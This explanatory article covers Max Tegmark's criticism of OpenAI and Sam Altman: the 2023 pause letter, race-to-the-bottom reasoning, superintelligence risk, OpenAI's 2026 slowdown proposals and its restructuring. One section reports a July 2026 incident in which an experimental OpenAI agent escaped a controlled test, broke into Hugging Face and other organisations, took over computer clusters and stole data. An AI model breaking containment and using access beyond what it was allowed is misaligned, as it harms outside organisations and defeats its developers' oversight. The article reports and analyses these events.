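# Max Tegmark's criticism of OpenAI and Sam Altman

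## The 2023 pause letter and Altman's reply

Max Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who researches physics and artificial intelligence (AI). He co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, above all from AI. Since 2023 he has criticised the AI company OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over how fast the company builds more capable systems, its pursuit of machines far cleverer than people, its move away from nonprofit control and its safety practices. The earliest of these disputes was over a March 2023 open letter in which FLI asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months.

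Tegmark's co-founders at FLI include Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype. Fortune (2023) counted the institute among the most vocal groups calling for AI regulation. Tegmark was its president when the letter came out, and he was still at MIT when Democracy Now! interviewed him in July 2026.

OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In March 2023, with Microsoft's backing, it released GPT-4, a more capable large language model. Such models learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, which takes a great deal of computing power. OpenAI's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work about as well as a well-educated human. According to the AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the industry, companies such as OpenAI revived the term in the 2010s as shorthand for machines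 that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Tegmark expects it to follow AGI quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI with little or no human work. Tegmark, like others, uses these terms loosely. In an interview for *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he credited GPT-4 with a kind of AGI that experts had thought was decades away, then cited a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2026.

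### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, and newspapers were covering it by 29 March. Its central demand was that all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly.

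FLI wanted the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and wanted outside auditors to check that the labs followed them. Systems that met the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted developers to help governments set up regulators for AI, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and pay for safety research. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there.

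OpenAI was the only company FLI quoted in the body of the letter. In February 2023 OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." FLI addressed the letter to every lab, but held OpenAI in particular to a condition OpenAI had proposed.

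The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk, an adviser to FLI. FLI now lists 31,810 signatures. Early on, it published names without checking them, and the list briefly included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had not signed. Participants noticed the error in *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. FLI removed the name and tightened its checks. Altman did not sign, and neither did the heads of two rival labs, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

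### What Altman said at MIT

Altman gave his fullest public answer to the letter on 13 April 2023, when he spoke to an MIT audience by video. Lex Fridman, an MIT researcher and podcaster, asked for his thoughts on it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*.

"There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with," Altman said of the letter, according to Business Insider. He gave the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training more than six months before its release, using the interval to study the model's safety and reduce its risks. But he objected that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Slashdot's *OpenAI's CEO Says Company Isn't Training GPT-5 and 'Won't For Some Time'* quotes from The Verge's report. He also said the letter was not the "optimal way to address it", according to Musto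 (2023) in *OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over*.

Altman also complained that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was already training GPT-5. He said OpenAI was not doing so and would not "for some time". He added that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had "totally left out" (The Decoder, 2023).

The second complaint is about half right. The pause covered only the training of new models, not what companies might build on existing ones, such as software that lets a model browse the web or run its own code. Tegmark worried about such uses. In *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, a clip from his appearance on Fridman's podcast, he says companies had already taught AI to write code and connected it to the internet, two things safety researchers had long warned against. But "totally" is an overstatement,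 since FLI also asked in the letter for research to refocus on making the most powerful existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret.

Another remark Altman made at the same event strengthens the charge about nuance. He thought the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models "in other ways". FLI's letter set the threshold at systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 without saying how to measure power, and its FAQ referred to models "larger" than GPT-4. If progress stopped depending on size, a limit on size would restrict the wrong systems. Meyer (2023), writing in Fortune, doubted that smaller models would appease regulators. They did not reassure Tegmark either. When Albergotti asked him about the trend, he compared it to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase. The comparison exposes a difficulty for his own proposals. He wanted governments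 to begin by monitoring the huge data centres that train large models, which he said were visible from space, but small, capable models would be much harder to monitor.

### Was OpenAI training GPT-5?

Altman was right about the wording. The first version of the letter called for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 "(including the currently-being-trained GPT-5)". FLI's current version omits the parenthetical.

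It is harder to settle whether the parenthesis was false, because most of the evidence comes from Altman. The Decoder pointed out that analysts at Morgan Stanley had suggested in February 2023 that training was under way. But Altman repeated his denial, saying in May that OpenAI would not train GPT-5 in the next six months and in June that it was nowhere close to starting. On a visit to MIT in May 2024, which MIT News covered, he still spoke of the model as something to come, saying that "what we want out of GPT-5 or 6 or whatever" was a very good reasoning engine. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after the letter, which fits Altman's account better than FLI's first wording. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, the model was trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but the date training began is not public.

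The correction still leaves the main request unanswered. FLI had asked for a halt to anything more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. A denial about GPT-5 does not cover every stronger system, because a company decides for itself which model gets the next number. OpenAI released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, the two it compared with GPT-5 at the launch.

If Altman's statements in April and May were true, OpenAI may have come close to observing the pause for its next flagship model, since they covered the whole six months that FLI had asked for. But OpenAI did not promise this in advance, let anyone verify it or make it part of an agreement with other labs. Those were the steps that could have changed what competitors did.

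### Tegmark's explanation: nobody can stop alone

Tegmark's main statement of his argument in the spring of 2023 was his conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast. According to *Summary*, a listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, he recorded it a few hours before FLI published the letter. That was about two weeks before Altman spoke at MIT, so the conversation is not a rebuttal of Altman.

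Tegmark was gentle about Altman there. He said Altman and Hassabis both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once things became frightening, but commercial pressure was making them go faster than they were comfortable with. He called this pressure "Moloch", after an essay that uses the ancient god as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off. It is more commonly called a race to the bottom, in which each company becomes less cautious because it expects its rivals to do the same. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a written summary of the episode, he saw the letter as outside pressure on the whole industry at once, which would help executives who wanted to slow down but could not defend doing so alone to their shareholders.

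Suppose there are only two companies, A and B, and each must either pause or train a more powerful model. In each cell, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second how good it is for B. The numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

| | B pauses | B trains |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A trains | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by training, because it captures the market. If B trains, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by training. Training is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both train and get 1 each, even if neither is reckless or greedy. Both would have preferred the 3 they would get from pausing together.

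Tegmark gives regulation the role of making pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other does. If a government deducts 2 points from any company that trains, training while the other pauses yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from a joint pause. Training while the other also trains yields −1, which is less than the 0 from pausing.

Six months after the letter, Tegmark told MIT Technology Review, in an interview AIPressRoom reposted as *Six months on from the “pause” letter*, that AI leaders were very concerned themselves, "but they all know they can't pause alone". The interviewer identified the leaders in brackets as Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Tegmark said a company that paused alone would lose to its competitors, "and then that CEO will be replaced with someone who doesn't want to pause". He argued that only governments could impose safety standards that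 forced everyone to stop. He excused Musk, who had signed the letter and then founded an AI company, on the same grounds, saying that without a general pause Musk felt he had to keep competing.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a similar argument within days of the letter. When asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop, he replied, "if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" (Fortune, 2023). He saw no effective way to pause without involving governments.

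No government stepped in, and no lab announced a pause. Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate one. His key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, and he thought the letter had been a great success in that respect. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) similarly concluded that the organisers had failed to get a pause but might be winning over public opinion in the longer term. Tegmark now wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that must approve a medicine before a company can sell it.

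### How much of the blame is Altman's?

If Tegmark's model is right, it would be unreasonable to blame Altman for failing to stop OpenAI by himself, since another company would probably have taken the lead and OpenAI might have replaced him. Some people thought a lone pause would be harmful. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that OpenAI was so far ahead in early 2023 that it was the only lab FLI was really asking to halt. On this view, OpenAI would lose six months of its lead, the others would catch up, and several evenly matched companies might race harder than one leader with room to slow down.

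However, OpenAI's inability to pause alone was a reason to sign the letter. FLI had asked all the key actors to pause, with governments stepping in if they did not, so Altman could have supported the request without giving up any of OpenAI's lead. At MIT, he objected to the letter's details and method but did not propose a different joint pause.

A sharper objection is that the companies were less helpless than Tegmark supposed. *An easy coordination problem* points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a grave danger, and asks what would stop the four from agreeing to pause together. Tegmark's rhetoric lends this some support. He called the contest a "suicide race", meaning that whoever builds uncontrollable AI first loses along with everybody else. If the executives believed that, the 4 in the table should be a 2, and each company would prefer to pause as long as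 it trusted the other to do the same. The problem would then be one of trust, which talks and inspections can help with, and the executives would bear more responsibility for not trying.

Four executives could not have bound Meta or the Chinese labs, though, and competition law might have prevented a private agreement between rivals. Hassabis objected to the letter on similar grounds, saying that a pause would be useless unless the whole world took part, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. Tegmark thought the Chinese obstacle was overrated, because the Communist Party had its own reasons to fear a company that built something it could not control. OpenAI probably kept going mostly because the regulation did not exist. Altman bears a smaller responsibility, for how hard he pushed for the rules that would have let everyone stop.

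Altman's record on this in 2023 is mixed. He told a US Senate hearing on 16 May that a new agency should license the most capable models, which was close to Tegmark's own proposal. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Amodei also signed it, according to TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*. Altman had already called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015.

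Tegmark does not mention the extinction statement in either of his September interviews. His remark that the AI leaders were "very concerned themselves" is consistent with it, and he told MIT Technology Review that he knew them well enough to sense their sincerity in private. But the statement did not commit its signatories to any specific action. Altman signed it in May, continued to reject FLI's pause, and did not publicly support slowing development until 2026.

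## OpenAI's pursuit of superintelligence

By October 2025, Tegmark wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, far more than a six-month pause. FLI had just published the Superintelligence Statement, its call for one, and he defended it on American public radio in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, he returned to the subject in Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*. Both times, he cited Altman's writing as evidence of where OpenAI was heading.

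### Why the winner would lose

Tegmark's argument, assembled from the two interviews, has four steps:

1. Thinking is information processing, and machines could do it far better than brains.
2. Intelligence gives power, so a smarter species tends to dominate a less intelligent one.
3. Superintelligence would amount to a new species, smarter than humans and able to pursue goals of its own.
4. Humans would therefore lose control to it, and its builders would lose control along with everyone else.

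To support the claim about machines, Tegmark points out that a brain has to fit inside a body, whereas a company can fill a hangar-sized data centre with computers and train them on everything ever written. He does not think AI has caught up with people yet. He told Democracy Now! that he and some colleagues had estimated that GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57%. But he expects recursive self-improvement to carry AI far beyond people soon after it catches up.

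Some critics reject the idea of superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects to the few companies chasing it, not to AI progress in general. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, argues that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Brock is criticising Altman, but Tegmark makes the same assumption when he says that AI might surpass human intelligence by as much as humans surpass snails. Tegmark's argument can still hold without a single scale of intelligence, because it only requires machines that beat people at the skills that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.

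Tegmark uses the example of a zoo to argue that intelligence gives power. Humans can cage tigers because they are smarter, not stronger. A lion cannot foresee how people will trick it or understand how a rifle works. He thinks people would be just as helpless against superintelligence, and could no more unplug it than they could a heat-seeking missile. He credits the idea to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who, he says, concluded in 1951 that such machines would end up in charge by default.

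The zoo comparison is the weakest part of Tegmark's argument. It gives good reason to think that people would lose a conflict with superintelligence, but not that there would be a conflict. Evolution gave tigers and humans drives of their own, and nobody designed humans to serve tigers, whereas companies design AI and try to train it to do what people want. To show that a conflict would happen, Tegmark also needs to show that nobody knows how to give such a machine goals that people can rely on.

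President Trump takes the opposite view of the race, saying in a clip that Democracy Now! played before the interview, "Whoever wins with AI is going to win." Tegmark answered that the first to build superintelligence "will lose", and that everyone else will lose with them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also rejects the alarm. According to Semafor, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". Sharing it widely would help if the danger were concentrated power, but if Tegmark is right that nobody can control it, sharing would only increase the number of people who could lose control of it.

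### Who gets to decide

Tegmark also objects to OpenAI building superintelligence even if the company could keep it under control. He told The World that bringing a smarter species to Earth would be like letting aliens invade, and that the decision should not belong to "unelected tech nerds in San Francisco". Even if humanity survived, he said, he would not want his two-year-old son to grow up economically obsolete.

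OpenAI accepted the principle behind this in 2023. *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world "should democratically decide" the bounds for AI systems, though OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design a way for them to do so. The company kept building anyway, partly because it believed the technology would lead to a much better world. Tegmark therefore objects here to OpenAI's conduct more than to its stated principles.

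He also told The World that he had known "all of these CEOs" for many years, and that in private they usually say superintelligence is more or less inevitable and so dangerous that "only I can do it safely". His word is the only evidence for this. He did not name anyone, so the remark is not evidence about Altman in particular. It also fits poorly with how he excused the same executives in 2023, when he said competition was forcing them to go faster than they liked. A chief executive who thinks nobody else can build superintelligence safely has a reason to race even without that pressure.

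### What Altman wrote in "The Merge"

Tegmark told Democracy Now! that Altman had written that humans would be the first species "to create their own successor", a robotic species able to outsmart them in every way. The nearest line is in Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge*: "We will be the first species ever to design our own descendants."

The paraphrase is partly fair. Altman did expect machines smarter than people, and he thought humanity might turn out to be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer) and then fade away. But he did not mention robots, and he described this as one of two possible futures, not as something he wanted. The other was a merge between humans and machines, which he called "probably our best-case scenario".

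In the earlier interview Tegmark had said that Altman's vision was for humans to merge with machines, and complained that a "tech bro in San Francisco" was deciding this for his son. Altman did favour a merge, but Tegmark left out Altman's reason and how little a merge might involve. Altman believed that superhuman AI was coming unless humanity destroyed itself first, and that two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict. He favoured merging as a way to avoid that conflict. A merge could mean electrodes in the brain or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and he thought it had already begun with phones and social media. He did not propose forcing anyone to take part.

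Altman's reasoning, which Tegmark left out, is close to Tegmark's own. Both men fear what happens when humans share a planet with something smarter, but they disagree about whether anyone can prevent it. Altman wrote that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Tegmark's counterexample is human cloning. He says it could have been very profitable, but scientists and the public rejected it as disgusting, and it became stigmatised and then illegal. If superhuman AI is inevitable, merging with it may be a sensible precaution, but otherwise Altman has been helping to create the danger he hoped to escape.

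Other readers of the essay are just as divided. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* equates the outcome Altman considers good with human extinction, while Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* welcomes a fusion of humans and machines as a way for people to keep their grasp on the world.

The essay was nine years old when Tegmark cited it in July 2026. Altman had not dropped the idea entirely. TechRadar reported that he wrote in June 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and The Debrief linked the essay to Merge Labs, his new company for connecting brains to computers. But on 1 May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them". The Nation (2026) doubted his sincerity, given his earlier writing. Tegmark could have made the same argument, but he did not mention the newer post.

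### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an experimental agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, had escaped from a controlled test. It had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and OpenAI later said the agent had also broken into several other companies. Tegmark said the agent had spent four and a half days on its task before it found that the best way to complete it was to get onto the open internet. By his account, it entered four outside organisations, took over several computer clusters and stole data from Hugging Face.

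Altman said on a podcast that this was "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally" and that OpenAI had stopped training the model, Semafor reported.

Tegmark called it a "canary in the coal mine". He accepted that it had done no enormous harm, but said it showed that people should stop thinking of advanced AI as passive chatbots and see it as "an alien type of being" with goals of its own. Senator Bernie Sanders drew a similar lesson, writing to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg in August that their companies were losing control of the technology they were developing (Sanders, 2026).

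The incident is good evidence that containment can fail and that an agent may pursue a task in ways its developers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that the agent had goals of its own, since by Tegmark's account it was trying to finish its assigned task. That may not be much comfort, because an agent can take control of other people's computers without wanting power. But OpenAI could still stop training the model afterwards, whereas Tegmark fears systems that nobody could stop. One escape by a much less capable system cannot show how likely such systems are.

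### What Tegmark wants done

One of Tegmark's remedies, which he had already proposed in 2023, is to require safety approval before AI systems are released, as with drugs. He said AI companies are "less regulated than sandwiches" because an inspector who finds rats in a kitchen can stop a shop selling food, but could not stop the owner releasing a superintelligent robot. He argued that rules for medicines had ended disasters such as thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, and that AI companies would likewise invest heavily in safety if they needed approval to sell their products.

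This remedy would not have prevented the July incident, because OpenAI was running the agent internally and had not released it. To prevent a similar escape, regulators would need authority over what companies train and test, as well as what they sell.

Tegmark's second proposal would restrict research inside the labs. He told Democracy Now! that there must be "a red line, that nobody is allowed to do recursive self-improvement". He compared it to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities to study them. The line would be hard to draw. Tegmark described the full version as one model building the next at the press of a button, but he also said that companies were already pushing to have AI take over their own workers' jobs. He did not say where a regulator should set the limit between an AI that helps programmers and one that replaces the whole research staff.

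The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The first condition addresses Tegmark's fear of losing control, and the second addresses his objection on democratic grounds. Several Nobel laureates signed the statement.

Tegmark overstated public opposition when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). The poll that accompanied the statement found that 5% of American adults supported the status quo, in which companies developed advanced AI without regulation. The other 95% did not all oppose a race, since some may have wanted only modest regulation or had no opinion. The more relevant figure is the 64%, still a clear majority, who agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence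 until it is provably safe and controllable.

Enforcing limits on AI may be harder than persuading people to accept them. Hyperdimensional argues that such limits would require an unprecedented degree of government surveillance and coercion. Tegmark's cloning precedent does not fully answer this objection, because cloning never became an industry, while AI already attracts enormous investment. The precedent does show that profitable technology can sometimes be stopped, which is all he claimed.

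Tegmark called the objection about China a "red herring" because, as he had said in 2023, the Chinese government would not tolerate a company building something it could not control. He added that China had recently cracked down on AI girlfriends and already required labels on AI-generated content, whereas Trump had just said that China had "virtually no controls". He also said that Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev had made nuclear deals without much trust in each other, because neither wanted a nuclear war.

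Tegmark is right that China regulates AI, but rules on chatbots and labels do not show that it would give up pursuing superintelligence. A government that wants control may hope to build a powerful system that it can control. Tegmark also said that agreements with China would be "quite easy" once there was political will to regulate. The reaction to the AI companies' own warnings in September 2026 suggests otherwise. *After the Crazy Weekend* (Adelson, 2026), a Hebrew article for the Israeli news site ynet, reported that both Trump and China dismissed the warnings.

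### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI began to talk openly about slowing down in the weeks after the July incident. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and the company backed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

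Tegmark welcomed the letter as a call to "at least build some brakes". The employees asked for much less than he had, wanting the option to slow down later rather than a ban. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* quotes them as saying only that society "may need the option to buy time".

In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and alignment (whether AI does what people intend), according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted this on 6 September as a sign that the industry was coming to agree.

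Altman told staff that month that OpenAI was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). When Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September, Altman quickly agreed (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Adelson reported that Altman then said he wanted outside evaluators, the same rules for every major company, and a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe enough) from companies before they train stronger models.

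Altman asked for a safety case before training, an earlier check than the pre-release approval Tegmark proposed. Such a check could have applied to a model like the one in the July incident, although its value would depend on who judged the safety case and whether they could reject it.

### The November proposal

On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. They proposed that AI labs agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

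In the essay, Altman and Brockman concede much of Tegmark's argument about control. They wrote that even "perfectly aligned AI" might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They also wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2017 Altman thought that superhuman AI was going to happen and that probably nobody could stop it, but he was now treating it as a choice, as Tegmark had urged.

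Altman and Brockman did not accept a ban. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and their two principles do not prohibit recursive self-improvement. Tegmark would lift his ban only after the public wanted superintelligence and scientists agreed that it was safe. OpenAI would let development continue up to each limit, then allow more once a lab had proved its safeguards. Altman and Brockman said that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This was the second time they had accepted Tegmark's democratic principle, but they still offered no way to put it into practice.

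OpenAI also wants its rivals to accept the same limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's argument that cautious labs would fall behind without shared rules. Tegmark made the same race-to-the-bottom argument on the executives' behalf in 2023. But a lab can evidently stop alone for a while, even if it cannot do so indefinitely. By its own account, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from an isolated test environment, and it did so "at a real competitive cost".

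The largest gap is that OpenAI did not specify the limit. Constantin notes that the company did not say where to set the first one, who would check that labs complied or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI did suggest a way to measure progress. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *N* pieces of text that actually came next, then

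perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / *N* ).

A model that gave the correct continuations probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four options each time. Lower perplexity is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure of intelligence, and thanks OpenAI for publishing its own scores despite the real disadvantage to itself.

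FLI's 2023 letter gave no way to measure the limit it set. OpenAI has now offered a measure, perplexity, but has not set a limit. Pachocki would apply the measure to base models, before the further training that turns them into assistants and agents, so two systems with the same score could differ greatly in what they can do. Perplexity also compares models with one another, whereas OpenAI wants a limit relative to people.

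Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's essay excellent but argued that not wanting to hand the future over to AI "is not a plan". He wrote that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build superintelligence if nobody can find a good plan even for an aligned one. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wished that someone could do something about Altman's worries.

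Tegmark does not appear to have responded publicly to Altman's September remarks or the November essay. News coverage presents both as proposals to governments and other labs rather than replies to him, and it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI has answered his argument directly.

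## OpenAI's restructuring and its subpoena to Tegmark's institute

Altman and Brockman's promise to keep people in control of AI depends partly on who controls OpenAI. The company began as a charity, and a nonprofit still formally controls it, but in 2025 it gave its investors more power and removed the limit on their profits. Academics, charities and former employees fought these changes. Tegmark is not known to have commented on them publicly, and neither he nor FLI signed *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter that set out the case against them in April 2025. The dispute involved him indirectly when OpenAI sent FLI a subpoena, a legal demand for information, during a lawsuit with Elon Musk.

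### From charity to public benefit corporation

Altman, Musk, Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They did not want Google, which owned the leading lab, DeepMind, to build AGI first. OpenAI announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it raised $130.5 million in donations, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025). Musk put in $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

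Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, as OpenAI's lawyers later told California's attorney general in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. Investors could earn only up to a cap, and any profits owed to them beyond it would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The nonprofit alone would govern AGI, and Microsoft, the main investor, had no rights to it.

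The board had the legal authority to remove Altman as chief executive and did so in November 2023, but it reinstated him after virtually all of OpenAI's employees backed him. Critics later attributed this support to the employees' financial stakes, which OpenAI called an "outrageous claim".

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating its business from its nonprofit. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Fortune (2024) reported that the nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation, but the corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business" while the nonprofit turned to charitable work in health care, education and science.

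OpenAI backed down on 5 May 2025, saying the nonprofit would stay in control. By then the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, were examining the plan, and former employees and charities had asked them to block it (Fortune (2025)). OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after the two attorneys general won 20 concessions in return for not objecting.

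The group behind the April letter compared the three arrangements in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). These are the main differences:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can overrule the company on safety and security |
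| Mission or profit first? | Mission | Directors balance the two | Mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
| Who governs AGI? | Nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

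### Who can remove the directors

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, so they do not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. Fortune (2026) put Microsoft's stake at 27% and wrote that the Foundation had "ceded 74% control", which treats ownership as control.

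Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the October 2025 stakes, Microsoft and the other investors have 74% of the vote and could remove a director without the Foundation's support if holders of about nine-tenths of their shares voted for removal. The investors other than Microsoft have 47%, too little to do so alone. Investors would therefore find it hard to force a director out, and the Foundation would choose the replacement.

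The overlap between the two boards is the bigger weakness. They shared all but one member when the restructuring took effect, so when the Foundation's directors consider whether to dismiss the corporation's directors, they are mostly judging themselves. The attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. This may help conscientious directors, but it doesn't give the Foundation an independent majority.

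### The case against the change

Ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed *Not for Private Gain*. So did Stuart Russell, who had signed FLI's pause letter. *Not for Private Gain* argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, that building AGI was only one means to that end, and that a charity with that purpose could not give up control of the technology, whatever it received in exchange. It compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

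They also objected that the December plan would leave nobody able to enforce the mission. Under the 2019 structure, the attorneys general could act if the nonprofit's directors neglected their duty to the public. The plan would have let only shareholders sue the corporation's directors over how they balanced profit against the public good, and shareholders would usually want more profit.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied to the signatories that "our nonprofit will be strengthened" and that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI (Fortune). OpenAI answered the same objection more fully on 15 May in its letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, which responded to a separate petition by nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would keep control, appoint every director and be able to remove any of them "at any time, for any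 reason". A sale of the company or a change to its mission would also require the nonprofit's consent.

OpenAI was right about its plans as they stood in May, but its lawyers accused the petitioners of "factual misconceptions". The petitioners had written on 9 April, before OpenAI dropped its plan for a corporation that would run itself, and they had understood that part of the plan correctly.

OpenAI's other defence was that it needed the money. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned it down because of its unusual structure, and that those who did invest had done so on condition that it change. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI instead. Tegmark had described this race to the bottom in 2023, and OpenAI was now using it as a reason to loosen a restraint. Those who signed the April letter had anticipated the argument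 and answered that OpenAI's duty to humanity was the main thing that set it apart from its rivals, so giving that up to beat them would defeat the purpose.

The signatories' argument about nonprofit control is stronger than OpenAI's. OpenAI showed that investors disliked the profit caps and wanted ordinary shares, but not that issuing those shares required the nonprofit to give up control. Its retreat in May suggests that investors could not have insisted on both ordinary shares and an end to nonprofit control.

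### What the settlement changed

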